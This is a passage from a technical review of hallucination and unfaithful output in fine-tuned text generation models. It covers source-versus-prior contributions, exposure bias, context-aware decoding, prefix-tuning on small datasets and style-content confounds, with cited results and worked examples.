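p(x, yₜ | prefix) = p(yₜ | prefix) × p(x | yₜ, prefix)

Setting the right-hand sides equal and dividing by p(x | prefix) gives

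p(yₜ | x, prefix) = p(yₜ | prefix) × p(x | yₜ, prefix) / p(x | prefix)

The first factor is the language-model prior, the token's probability without the source. The fraction is the evidence from the source. It is above 1 if the source makes the token more likely and below 1 if less likely. When we compare two candidate tokens, p(x | prefix) is the same for both and cancels out.

In the clinic notice example, suppose that after the prefix "After 4 p.m. the clinic", the prior gives "must" a probability of 0.5 and the correct word, "can", 0.2, because most notices of this kind state duties. The source then has to favour "can" by more than 2.5 to 1 for "can" to win. If it favours "can" by only 2 to 1, the products are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for "must" and 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for "can", so "must" wins even though the model used the source and the source favoured the right word. At 4 to 1, "can" wins by 0.8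 to 0.5.

The network outputs only the product of the two factors, so researchers have to estimate the prior by running a model without the source. *Dissecting Generation Modes for Abstractive Summarization Models via Ablation and Attribution* did this for a BART summarizer fine-tuned on BBC articles. For 17.6% of the tokens in its summaries, pretrained BART and the summarizer, both run without the article, made nearly the same prediction as the summarizer did with it. For 69.6% of the tokens, neither model's prediction without the article was close to the summarizer's prediction with it.

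About half of the tokens that didn't depend on the article were prepositions and determiners, where a strong prior does no harm. Others completed familiar names, such as "Khan" after "Sadiq" in a summary about the London mayoral election. In the same summary, "Cameron" after "David" did depend on the article. "Khan" was correct, but an equally strong prior could easily produce the wrong surname for a less famous Sadiq.

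A summary that depends on the source isn't necessarily faithful to it either. In another article, the dressage rider Charlotte Dujardin said that her horse would retire after the Olympics in Rio. The summarizer combined information from two sentences and produced a summary in which Dujardin retires instead of the horse.

The prior should matter most when the model is unsure what comes next. van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, looked for this in 500 BBC summaries in which annotators had marked unsupported words. The entropy of a fine-tuned BART's predictions, which is higher when probability is spread over more tokens, averaged 3.12 at the first token of an unsupported passage and 2.39 at supported tokens. They attribute this to an uncertain model falling back on words that were frequent in training.

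However, journalists wrote these summaries, and the model was only predicting their words. It would be uncertain about any fact missing from the article, no matter how strong its prior was. The result shows that uncertainty marks the places where hallucinations could start, but it is weak evidence that the prior causes them.

### How much of a prediction comes from the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured the balance between source and prefix inside the network. They used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the predicted token and works backwards through the layers. At each step, the method divides a neuron's share of the score among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each one contributed:

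Rᵢ←ⱼ = Rⱼ × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺

Here Rⱼ is the share of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the value of neuron i multiplied by the weight that connects it to j. The plus sign means that only positive contributions count. If a neuron has a share of 0.6 and two neurons below it contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. A third neuron that pushed the value down receives nothing. (Attention layers need a more complicated rule, but it follows the same principle.)

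Each step only redistributes the total, so it stays the same down to the input tokens. When the total is set to 1, the source contribution is the sum of the source tokens' shares, and the remainder is the prefix's contribution.

Voita and colleagues trained English-French translation models on 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs, and averaged the results over 1,000 test pairs of equal length. Models trained on more data generally had a higher source contribution. Their source contribution was also concentrated on fewer tokens, which suggests that they had learned more precisely which words to translate next.

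Within a sentence, the source contribution fell as the translation grew, and it dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence marker. Voita and colleagues expected this, since a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to use and gives the model more text to continue fluently. Part of the fall may come from the method, because a longer prefix has more tokens to share in the score. The decline means that later words depend less on the source, but for these reasons it is not a fault in itself.

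The model relied on the source well enough while the translation was on track, but much less once the prefix had departed from the source. When it had to continue the beginning of an unrelated French sentence, the source contribution dropped at every position, even if that beginning was only one token long, and the remaining contribution was spread over many source tokens. When the prefix was the model's own translation, the source contribution was higher than with a human reference, perhaps because models write simpler sentences than people do.

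The balance also shifted during training. In the model trained on a million pairs, the source contribution first fell, then rose as the model learned to use a broader context, then changed direction again during a long stage when little else changed. Voita, Sennrich and Titov describe a matching order of learning in *Language Modeling, Lexical Translation, Reordering*, with translation models first learning to model the target language and only then improving as translators.

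These experiments can't show whether a few hundred pairs would leave a pretrained model in the early stage, where it writes fluently but makes little use of the source. The models started from random weights, and the smallest training set was 500 times as large as a fine-tuning set of 2,000 pairs. BART and T5 can already produce fluent text when fine-tuning starts and have been trained extensively to use an input, so their source contribution may be high from the beginning. Their copying in the Reddit experiment suggests that it is. The finding about data probably applies best to whatever is new in the task, because a model has to learn that from the labelled pairs alone.

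A high source contribution also doesn't mean that the model drew on the right source words. In Voita and colleagues' model, the source's end-of-sentence marker had much more influence than the ordinary words.

### Exposure bias

During training, the model predicts the next word from a correct prefix, but in use it has to continue from the words it has already generated. Researchers call this mismatch "exposure bias". Wang and Sennrich examined why it did so much damage in their medical translation system.

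For non-medical German sentences, one experiment compared the probability that the system gave to each token of the correct translation with the probability it gave to each token of a random English sentence of the same length from the medical test set. The correct translations were clearly more probable for the first few tokens, but after that the probabilities per token were about the same. So once a translation had started wrongly, the source did little to make the rest of the wrong sentence less likely.

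For example, a verse from the Koran tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth. The system translated it as "Do not drive or use machines." The first two words are right, but the rest is how a medicine leaflet would typically continue.

Translation software usually uses beam search, which keeps several partial translations at each step and continues the most probable ones. Keeping more translations increased the hallucination rate, from 27% with one to 33% with four and 39% with fifty. If hallucinations resulted only from unlucky early choices, a wider search should have corrected some of them. The increase suggests that the system often assigned a higher probability to the hallucination than to a good translation.

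The remedy was minimum risk training, which replaces the usual loss with an expected penalty over whole translations:

Risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

The sum runs over translations ỹ sampled from the model (four per source sentence here), with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. The penalty Δ is 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score against the reference y. Suppose the model gives a fluent but unrelated translation a probability of 0.7 and a good one 0.3, and the penalties are 0.9 and 0.2. The risk is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If training reverses the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.41. Because the translations are sampled from the model, it learns from its own prefixes, and a fluent translation of the wrong content gets a high penalty.

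After this training, the gap in probability between correct and unrelated sentences widened. Hallucinations fell to 24%, 26% and 32% for the three search widths. The Koran verse became "Do not apply to dleugner", whose last word is a mangled piece of the German for "deniers". Wang and Sennrich prefer this to a complete hallucination, and a reader would at least notice that something was wrong.

Wang and Sennrich suspected that exposure bias makes a model rely too heavily on the prefix, but they didn't measure this reliance. Voita and colleagues measured it and found that, after a random prefix, a model with minimum risk training had a higher source contribution than the other models they compared. But minimum risk training also scores whole translations instead of single tokens, so the reduction in exposure bias may not be the only cause.

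Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of the prefix. During ordinary training, they replaced 10% of the tokens in the prefixes with random ones, and the source contribution rose. When they instead replaced 10% of the source tokens, the source contribution after a random prefix fell. A model evidently learns to depend less on the less reliable input.

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Addressing Exposure Bias With Document Minimum Risk Training*, studied a case closer to fine-tuning on a small dataset. They fine-tuned trained biomedical translation models on about 28,600 English-German or 67,500 English-Spanish pairs from medical abstracts. Some of the English sentences contain an article title in square brackets that is missing from the German or Spanish text, so the model learned from these pairs to neglect part of the source.

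After ordinary fine-tuning, the English-German model translated a bracketed title about work-related strain and sleep as "Zusammenfassung" ("summary"). The word is a natural way to begin an abstract but has nothing to do with the title. With a version of minimum risk training that scores several sentences together, the model translated the full title.

The improvement was less clear for a title about whether compression garments help elite canoeists. The model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote a fluent sentence about a study of canoeists but left out the garments. The model with minimum risk training included them but mistranslated the title into German to mean that the study led to the garments' effectiveness. This distorts the title, although a reader at least learns what the study was about. On the test set, minimum risk training raised BLEU for English and German by only 0.2 to 0.3 points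 over ordinary fine-tuning. Saunders and Byrne did not count hallucinations, so the examples don't show how common they are.

### Training on disfluent text

If a predictable prefix weakens the model's reliance on the source, training on unpredictable prefixes should strengthen it. Sánchez-Cartagena, Esplà-Gomis and colleagues (2024), in *Non-fluent synthetic target-language data improve neural machine translation*, tried this on ten translation tasks with between 102,000 and 188,000 training pairs each. They made extra pairs by corrupting the originals. In some, they reversed the word order of the reference, so that "breaking the pyramid" became "pyramid the breaking". In others, they swapped words at random, or replaced a source word and its translation with an unrelated word and its translation.

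A special token at the start of each source indicated which kind of output the model should produce, so that it wouldn't write backwards in normal use. The last part of training used only the original pairs.

To estimate the source's influence, the researchers added random noise to the source token vectors and measured how much the probability of the next token varied. They then did the same for the prefix and calculated the source's share of the total. The table gives averages over the ten tasks and includes SeqMix, a rival method that makes new pairs by combining parts of two existing ones.

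| Training data | BLEU | Source influence |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 36.3 | 68.7% |
| With SeqMix | 36.9 | 64.2% |
| With reversed references | 37.3 | 77.3% |
| With replaced word pairs | 38.0 | 69.1% |
| With reversed, swapped and replaced words | 38.3 | 75.8% |

The combined method produced the best translations and had a much higher source influence than ordinary training, as the account predicts. The other results fit the account less well. Replacing word pairs improved BLEU more than reversing the references did, but hardly changed the source influence. SeqMix improved BLEU slightly while lowering the source influence. Translations can therefore improve without the model relying more on the source, and source influence is not a reliable measure of translation quality. Replacing word pairs may help mainly by showing the model rare words in new contexts.

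The method was more useful on unfamiliar kinds of text, where hallucinations are most common. For a German-English system trained on transcripts of TED talks, it raised BLEU on information technology texts from 4.5 to 13.3 and source influence from 66% to 76%. The systems' errors on such texts often sound like speech. Given a German heading that means "advice on correct administration", the ordinary system produced "you know" followed by "evidence for die's application", while the system trained with the new method produced "clues to the right use". A system trained with a rival method translated "artikel 16" as "I was 16 years old."

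Sánchez-Cartagena and colleagues also compared the outputs with the references using a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together. The new method's outputs were generally closer to the references, which the researchers interpret as a sign of fewer hallucinations. No human raters confirmed this, but the large gains on unfamiliar text make it plausible.

### Context-aware decoding

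The prior can also be reduced without any training, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) showed in *Trusting Your Evidence*. Their method, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice for every token, once with the source and once without it. It then combines the two sets of logits, which are the raw scores that the software turns into probabilities:

softmax[(1 + α) × logit(yₜ | x, prefix) − α × logit(yₜ | prefix)]

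Softmax converts the result back into probabilities. When the task is to summarize an article, the second run leaves out the article but keeps the instruction. In terms of the earlier formula, the method multiplies the prior by the evidence raised to the power 1 + α, so α = 0 gives ordinary generation.

In the clinic notice, evidence of 2 to 1 for "can" was too weak to overcome the prior. With α = 0.5, raising the ratio to the power 1.5 increases it to about 2.8 to 1. This exceeds the required 2.5 to 1, so the model now writes "can".

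Shi and colleagues tested the method on summaries of news articles and on tasks in which the source conflicted with the model's memory. In one task, the model was instructed to end a proverb with an unusual word, such as "Better late than early". The instruction served as the source, so the second run left it out and kept only the start of the proverb. In another, the model answered questions using an article in which the correct answer had been replaced with a different name, and they counted the new name as correct. They used α = 0.5 for the summaries and α = 1 for the other tasks. The table compares LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, with FLAN-T5, a version of T5 that Google had also fine-tuned on many tasks with instructions.

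| | LLaMA-30B, ordinary | LLaMA-30B, context-aware | FLAN-T5-11B, ordinary | FLAN-T5-11B, context-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency, CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Factual consistency, BBC summaries | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
| Proverbs with an unusual ending | 25.8 | 50.6 | 82.0 | 88.7 |
| Questions on an altered article | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |
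| Questions on the original article | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |

One BBC article reported the death of the Irish actor Mick Lally after a short illness. With ordinary generation, the summary described him as a "Westminister actor" and gave his age as 82, neither of which came from the article. With context-aware decoding, the summary mentioned two of his television series, both named in the article.

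These results are the most direct evidence that the prior causes unfaithful output, because the weights stayed the same and only the balance between prior and evidence changed. Still, LLaMA also improved on the original articles, where the source and the facts agree, so some of its gain probably came from staying on task. FLAN-T5, which had already learned to use its input, gained much less in nearly every row. Its small loss on the original questions may be because it had seen that dataset in fine-tuning.

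The results for fine-tuned summarizers are weaker still. Van der Poel and colleagues had earlier tried a related method that subtracts a multiple of the log prior, but only when the model's entropy is above a threshold. For their fine-tuned BART, one automatic factuality score rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and another fell from 0.232 to 0.227. They used a separate language model to estimate the prior, which may have made the correction less accurate. BART may also have had little excess reliance on the prior left to correct after fine-tuning on about 200,000 summaries. Neither study tested a model fine-tuned on a few hundred pairs, where the method might help more.

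Increasing the source's influence can also turn a correct output into a wrong one. Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.90 without the source and 0.80 with it, while a wrong answer rises from 0.02 to 0.15. Ordinary generation still picks the correct answer. With α = 1, the correct answer gets a weight of 0.80 × (0.80 / 0.90) = 0.71 and the wrong one gets 0.15 × (0.15 / 0.02) = 1.13, so the method picks the wrong answer. It gives more weight to answers whose probability rises when the source is added, and an answer that was already very likely without the source has little room to rise.

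*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) reports errors of this kind in newer models. One question asked who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the accompanying passage named Michael Gambon. The model gave this answer with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding and two later variants that adjust α for each token all changed it to Richard Harris, the first actor.

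Their method uses the prediction without the passage when the two predictions are similar and the model is confident. Otherwise it uses the ordinary prediction with the passage, and strengthens the evidence only if that prediction is uncertain. They found that this strengthening was rarely needed. Using the prediction without the passage makes less sense for rewriting, because a model can't know what to rewrite without the source. Overcorrection is still a risk, so a developer would need to choose α by checking outputs for new errors as well as corrected ones.

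### Large language models

In large language models, other parts of the prompt can also compete with the source. In *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024) gave Llama-2 and Tower five example translations before each sentence to translate. Tower is a version of Llama-2 trained further on text in several languages, a third of it translations. Both models have 7 billion weights. The researchers measured how much each part of the prompt contributed to each output token, using a method that, like relevance propagation, follows contributions through the layers.

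Within a sentence, the pattern resembled that of the older translation models. In Tower, the prefix contributed more as the translation went on and the source contributed less near the end, although the source remained the largest contributor throughout. The examples in the prompt also had a strong influence, especially the first. In one case, Tower copied the first example's translation word for word instead of translating the new sentence, and the new sentence contributed only about a quarter as much as the source side of that example. The output was fluent, and the text competing with the source came from the prompt rather than the model's memory.

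Low source contribution correlated with hallucination in Tower but hardly at all in Llama-2, so it is of limited use as a warning sign. Zaranis and colleagues relate the difference to the kind of error, since Tower's hallucinations were mostly copied from the examples and Llama-2's were not. They did not test larger models, because the method needs too much memory.

Size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Shi and colleagues compared OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion weights, the larger ones gained more from context-aware decoding on tasks where the source text conflicts with what the model has memorized. The researchers suggest that larger models may rely more on what they already know. The OPT models weren't fine-tuned on instructions, though, and FLAN-T5's results show that such training can make a large difference.

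Newer models can even follow their input too readily. Tao and Agrawal chose questions that each model answered correctly without a passage, then added a misleading one. Accuracy fell for all five models they tested, including GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2. Asked when the United States normalized relations with China, one model changed its correct answer of January 1, 1979 to 1978, the year in the passage. Following the passage is a mistake when answering a question, but a model that rewrites a text should keep the year its source gives.

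## What a few hundred examples leave unspecified

A labelled dataset gives the right output only for the sources it contains. Many different rules would produce those outputs, but only some of them would preserve all of the content of a new source.

Suppose a model has to describe restaurants from short records. In its 50 training records, every restaurant that is unsuitable for families also has a low customer rating. The model could learn to write "low customer rating" when the record contains "customer rating: low", or when it contains "family friendly: no". Both rules fit all 50 references. The second produces a false statement only when a record combines "family friendly: no" with a better rating.

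More examples would eliminate the second rule, but there are very many possible records. If a record has eight fields and each may be present or absent, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations, even before counting the fields' different values. Fifty records can cover at most a fifth of these.

A model can also fit its training examples almost perfectly without learning a rule that works elsewhere. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) trained a model on 188 transcripts of financial-service conversations to label them, for instance by whether they passed a compliance check. The training loss fell from 0.322 to 0.017, but the loss on 21 held-out transcripts fell no lower than 0.13 before rising. If these losses are averages per token, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of 98% on the training transcripts and 88% at best on the held-out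 ones.

### A synonym costs as much as an error

The training loss has no term for meaning, as we saw with "can" and "must" in the clinic notice, so it does little to favour the right rule. Suppose the next word in the reference is "average" and the model gives it a probability of 0.05. This adds −ln 0.05 = 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) to the loss. The amount is the same whether the model gives 0.90 to "middling", a synonym here, or to "low", which is false.

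Fine-tuning lowers the logit of a synonym as much as that of a word with a different meaning if the model gives them the same probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to a word's logit is p − 1 for the reference word and p for any other word, where p is the word's current probability. If the reference word "average" has probability 0.05 and its main rival has probability 0.90, the gradients are −0.95 and 0.90, whether the rival is "middling" or "low". Much of the influence of a small dataset therefore goes into matching the annotators' choice of words.

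This also affects the decision about when to stop training. Developers often stop when the loss on held-out pairs no longer falls. Two versions of a model can have the same held-out loss even though one differs from the references only in wording and the other gets facts wrong.

### One restaurant, from 50 examples to 500

Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, fine-tuned GPT-2 to describe restaurants from records with up to eight fields, and BART to summarize BBC articles, using 50, 100, 200 or 500 training examples. For each size, they drew five samples and trained on each with two random seeds, then averaged the results over the ten models. To choose hyperparameters and decide when to stop training, they used a held-out set 30% as large as the training set, which is only 15 examples when the training set has 50.

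They compared full fine-tuning with their own method, prefix-tuning, which leaves all the model's weights unchanged. The "prefix" (not to be confused with the output generated so far) is a short series of trained vectors placed before the source, similar to those He, Zannettou and colleagues used to remove toxicity. In every layer, later tokens can draw on these vectors as if they were earlier text. For the restaurant task, prefix-tuning trains about 250,000 values, compared with the 345 million weights in the medium-sized GPT-2.

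With little data, the starting values of the vectors matter a lot. Li and Liang got poor and highly variable results with random values. They did much better starting from the values the model computes for real words, even irrelevant ones like "elephant", and slightly better still with relevant words like "summarization".

One of their test records describes The Eagle, a cheap coffee shop that serves Chinese food. It has an average customer rating, is in the riverside area near Burger King, and is not family friendly. The table shows the errors in the generated description at each training size.

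| Training examples | Full fine-tuning | Prefix-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Omits the food, price, rating and unsuitability for families | Omits the rating, area and unsuitability for families |
| 100 | Omits the food; gives the rating as "low" | Omits the food and unsuitability for families |
| 200 | Omits the unsuitability for families; gives the rating as "low" | Omits the unsuitability for families |
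| 500 | Omits the unsuitability for families | Omits the price |

All eight descriptions are fluent, but none is complete. With 50 examples, the fully fine-tuned model left out half of the record. With 100, it covered more fields but got the rating wrong, which is arguably worse for the owner of The Eagle than leaving it out. With 500, it got the rating right. Prefix-tuning didn't improve steadily either. The model trained on 200 examples included the price, but the one trained on 500 left it out.

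The model may have written the false rating because it had linked unsuitability for families with low ratings, as in the hypothetical example above. It could equally have had a general tendency to write "low", and Li and Liang don't trace the cause.

With these small sets of restaurant records, prefix-tuning outperformed full fine-tuning by 2.9 BLEU on average, and the gap narrowed as the datasets grew. "Prefix-Tuning: Optimizing Continuous Prompts for Generation" also reports that prefix-tuning tends to be more faithful, but it bases this on examples, such as descriptions of a coffee shop called The Eagle, and not on a count of errors. The coffee shop descriptions show that a false rating can occur, but not how often.

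### Fidelity across training sizes

In *Few-Shot Table-to-Text Generation with Prefix-Controlled Generator*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022) measured fidelity at the same four sizes. Their models described people, books and songs from tables of facts. Besides BLEU, they used PARENT, which compares the output with both the reference and the source table.

When the training set for songs grew from 50 to 500 examples, the BLEU score of T5 with prefix-tuning rose from 37.5 to 41.1, but its PARENT score went from 34.4 to 36.1 and then back to 34.6. For GPT-2 with prefix-tuning, BLEU rose from 32.5 to 36.1 while PARENT slipped from 31.7 to 31.5. So ten times as many examples brought the outputs closer to the human wording without making them noticeably more faithful. This doesn't happen with every kind of source, since both of T5's scores improved on people.

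Three volunteers also checked 100 outputs from each of three systems trained on 500 examples. They counted the facts that an output shared with the table and the reference, and the facts that contradicted the table or did not appear in it. The shared facts made up 62% of the total for a fine-tuned GPT-2 with a copy mechanism, 73% for T5 with prefix-tuning, and 75% for the researchers' own system, which is based on BART. In an example from the paper, a Portuguese footballer listed as a forward in the table became a midfielder in the output.

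Their system has a separate component that predicts which fields the reference will mention, and in what order. Although this component doesn't write sentences, it predicted only 53% of the fields correctly and in the right position after training on 50 examples, and 64% after 500. Some of these mistakes must come from differences between human writers, who don't all choose the same facts. But a model trained on their descriptions has the same difficulty identifying which facts are required.

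The problem persists in more recent models. *SCOPE* (2025) calls unfaithful output a common issue in large language models fine-tuned in the standard way. It tested them on summarizing text and describing data. The data included the restaurant records that Li and Liang used, which the paper describes as relatively simple.

### Topics missing from the training set

Li and Liang also tested what happens when the training examples are plentiful but leave out whole topics. They trained models to turn database facts about nine topics, such as monuments, into sentences, and tested them on five other topics. The full collection has 22,000 examples.

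| | BLEU, familiar topics | BLEU, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| Medium GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| Medium GPT-2, top two layers only | 53.6 | 18.9 |
| Medium GPT-2, adapters (3% of weights) | 60.4 | 48.3 |
| Medium GPT-2, prefix-tuning | 62.9 | 45.6 |
| Large GPT-2, full fine-tuning | 65.3 | 43.1 |
| Large GPT-2, prefix-tuning | 63.4 | 47.7 |

Full fine-tuning of the medium model worked well on familiar topics and badly on new ones. Thousands of examples evidently don't determine how a model handles a topic that none of them covers. Prefix-tuning and adapters lost much less on new topics, perhaps because they preserve what the model learned in pretraining, although Li and Liang call the reason an open question. Training only the top two layers produced the worst result, so freezing weights isn't enough by itself. With full fine-tuning, the large model did much better on new topics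 than the medium one, which reduced the advantage of prefix-tuning from 17.9 points to 4.6.

The differences were small for summarization. When Li and Liang trained BART on news articles and tested it on sports, prefix-tuning scored 31.5 on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with the reference, and full fine-tuning scored 30.3. Full fine-tuning scored higher on the ordinary test, where the topics matched, with 37.3 against 36.1. These are all overlap scores, so they don't measure how many facts the outputs got wrong.

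### Slot error rates in dialogue

Counting errors is easier when the source is a list of facts that the output must contain. In a booking assistant, one component decides what to tell the customer and passes it on as a dialogue act, which consists of an intent, such as "inform" or "confirm", and a set of slots with their values. Another component turns the act into a sentence. Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-shot Natural Language Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, define the slot error rate of a sentence as

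ERR = (p + q) / M

where M is the number of slots in the act, p is the number missing from the sentence, and q is the number of redundant ones in it. In one of their examples, the act has five slots for a laptop's name, type, memory, drive and weight. A fine-tuned GPT-2 left out the memory and added that people use the laptop for business computing. With one slot missing and one redundant, the rate is (1 + 1) / 5 = 40%.

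One benchmark has 50 training examples for each of six domains and 40 for the seventh, taxis. On average, under 9% of the combinations of intents and slots in its test set also appear in the training examples. In several older datasets the overlap is over 90%, so a model can do well on them without learning to handle new combinations.

Peng and colleagues compared an ordinary GPT-2 with SC-GPT, a GPT-2 that had an extra stage of training on about 400,000 pairs of dialogue acts and sentences before fine-tuning. The pairs came from other domains, so SC-GPT had seen many examples of the task but none about, say, restaurants.

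| Domain | Slot error rate, GPT-2 | Slot error rate, SC-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 13.5% | 3.9% |
| Laptops | 11.3% | 3.4% |
| Hotels | 11.5% | 2.8% |
| Televisions | 9.4% | 3.4% |
| Attractions | 21.1% | 12.7% |
| Trains | 19.3% | 7.7% |
| Taxis | 9.5% | 3.6% |

The extra stage reduced the error rate by more than half in every domain except attractions. This is probably because all 400,000 pairs follow the same convention of mentioning every slot and adding nothing. Fifty examples follow it too, but they also fit other rules. The real error rates are probably higher for both models, because the researchers generated five sentences for each act and kept the one with the fewest slot errors.

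They also split the restaurant test by whether the combination of intent and slots had appeared in training. GPT-2's error rate was 3.3% for familiar combinations and 17.4% for new ones, compared with 1.1% and 5.0% for SC-GPT. GPT-2's BLEU, which measures how closely its sentences match the references, fell only from 30.4 to 27.9, even though its error rate was about five times as high for new combinations.

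The slot error rate does not count some losses of meaning. One dialogue act specifies that Marnee Thai and Thanh Long is the *only* moderately priced match near the Outer Sunset that is good for dinner. GPT-2's output said there is such a restaurant in the area, but omitted "only" and dinner. The missing dinner counts as a slot error, but the missing "only" does not, because it is part of the intent, not a slot. People rated how well the sentences conveyed the required information on a scale from 1 to 3, giving GPT-2 2.54, SC-GPT 2.64 and the human references 2.92. The two models were closer on this measure than on slot error rate.

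### What the notation leaves open

The model may also have to learn from a small dataset how to interpret its input. In *Getting to Production with Few-shot Natural Language Generation Models*, Heidari, Einolghozati and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BART on 250 annotated examples to answer questions about the weather from structured data. In early experiments, they noticed that pretrained models could drop slots or fail to copy their values exactly.

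The data came as nested labels and brackets, which look nothing like BART's pretraining text. Heidari and colleagues therefore wrote simple templates that turn the data into rough English, such as "inform low temperature 20, high temperature 45, next weekend". They also tried replacing values like 20 with placeholders, which software fills in afterwards, so the model can't change the number.

Bracket notation was a problem mainly when there were few examples to learn it from. With few examples, human judges found 73.0% of the large BART's answers both correct and grammatical when the source and output used brackets. The share rose to 84.0% with rough English as the source and plain text as the output, and placeholders raised it to 85.2%. With the full training set of about 25,000 examples, a smaller BART did slightly better with brackets (90.2%) than with plain text (88.9%).

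Besides the 250 examples, Heidari and colleagues trained on three other domains and on answers that the model had generated for unlabelled data. They kept only the generated answers from which a second model reconstructed the data exactly. A small BART passed this check for 75.0% of a difficult test set, compared with 42.7% without the extra training.

Human judges accepted 97.8% of a similar model's answers on a test set that resembled real requests. A few hundred examples can therefore be enough for common requests but leave unspecified how the model should respond to many unusual ones. A developer who tests only common requests would not notice this gap.

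### When style and content occur together

The fine-tuning data for a rewriting task is supposed to teach a style, but if certain content usually appears with that style, a model can learn the content too. This may be why DialoGPT replaced "Republicans" with "Democrats", since nearly a quarter of its training pairs came from a conservative forum.

In a small dataset, such a link can arise by chance. Suppose half of the reviews in a set of 200 are positive, and 40 words unrelated to sentiment, such as "pizza" or "parking", each occur in four reviews. The probability that a given word's four reviews are all positive or all negative is about 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8, so on average five of the 40 words would appear with only one sentiment. In a set ten times as large, each word would occur in about 40 reviews, and the probability would fall to about two in a trillion.

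More data doesn't help if it all contains the same correlation. In *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, Hu and Li (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 to write reviews with a requested sentiment. They used 510,000 customer reviews, selected so that 90% of the restaurant reviews were positive and 90% of the others, such as those of shops, were negative. Although they requested only a sentiment, 78.7% of the model's outputs were about the subject that usually went with that sentiment in the training data, where 50% would mean no correlation.

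Their own method, which adds training objectives that keep a model's representation of the other content constant when the sentiment changes, reduced the figure to 59.8%. They also used it to reverse the sentiment of existing reviews. After training on the biased reviews, it produced the right sentiment in 77.0% of cases, with a BLEU of 42.3 against the source. On a standard set of restaurant reviews without the built-in link, it reached 91.9% and a BLEU of 57.3. The two sets differ in other ways too, but the results suggest that the link made it harder both to change the sentiment and to preserve the other content.

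Some styles almost require certain content. Financial writing is full of figures, so a model that learns to write like a financial analyst may learn to include figures even when it has none. In *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), two fine-tuned models invented numbers in 96.7% and 90.0% of their outputs when the source contained no absolute figures. The model they were fine-tuned from never did so under the same conditions. Adding figures to the source reduced the rate for one fine-tuned model but hardly changed it for the other.

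In *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) measured the same confusion in literary style. They gave a model an author's name and a short content description, such as a stranded group working together to survive, and had it write a passage in that author's style. They used classifiers to assess whether the passage sounded like the author, and two language models to assess whether it kept to the description.

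| | Style | Content | Overlap with the author's training text (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | 10.8 | 99.9 | 16.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 44.3 | 59.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, EDITORS | 55.1 | 68.2 | 27.4 |

GPT-4 followed the description almost perfectly but rarely sounded like the author, while the ordinary fine-tuned model sounded more like the author but often strayed from the description. The fine-tuned model's output overlapped heavily with the training text, which suggests that it strayed because it had learned the author's subjects as well as the style.

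EDITORS tries to separate the two. A language model first rewrites the training passages as neutral statements of their content, and the researchers train a temporary adapter on these statements. They then find the directions in the model's internal vectors to which this adapter responds most strongly, and remove those directions while training a new adapter on the original passages:

x′ = x − VVᵀx

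Here x is a vector inside the model and the columns of V are the content directions, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If x is (3, 4) and the only content direction is (1, 0), then x′ is (0, 4). The new adapter has to learn from what remains. Removing 16 directions instead of 4 raised the content score from 54.7 to 69.5 and changed the style score only slightly.

The clearest evidence comes from a small variation in which Wang and colleagues briefly trained the new adapter on the authors' original passages before removing the directions. The content score fell from 68.2 to 39.2, while the style score hardly changed, at 54.1 compared with 55.1. The early training had taught the model the authors' subjects without improving its style. No human readers checked these results. The losses may well be smaller in ordinary rewriting, which leaves a model much less to invent than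 a one-line description does.

### How much depends on chance

Two developers can use the same model, settings and number of examples and still end up with models that make different errors, partly because their examples differ. Suppose that 2% of public notices contain a condition with "unless", as the clinic notice does. A random sample of 50 notices has a 36% chance of containing none, because 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36. With 200 notices the chance is under 2%, and with 500 it is negligible. A model trained on a sample with no such notices would have to handle "unless" without having seen how to rewrite it.

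The other reason is the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed affects the order of the training batches and the parameters' starting values. In full fine-tuning, most of these values come from pretraining, so batch order probably matters more. Few studies compare several seeds, because each seed requires another training run.

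Most existing comparisons concern tasks other than rewriting. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) fine-tuned models with five seeds on a range of classification tasks. On RTE, where the model decides whether one text entails another, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 4.3 percentage points across seeds (a variance of 18.2). No seed was consistently the best.

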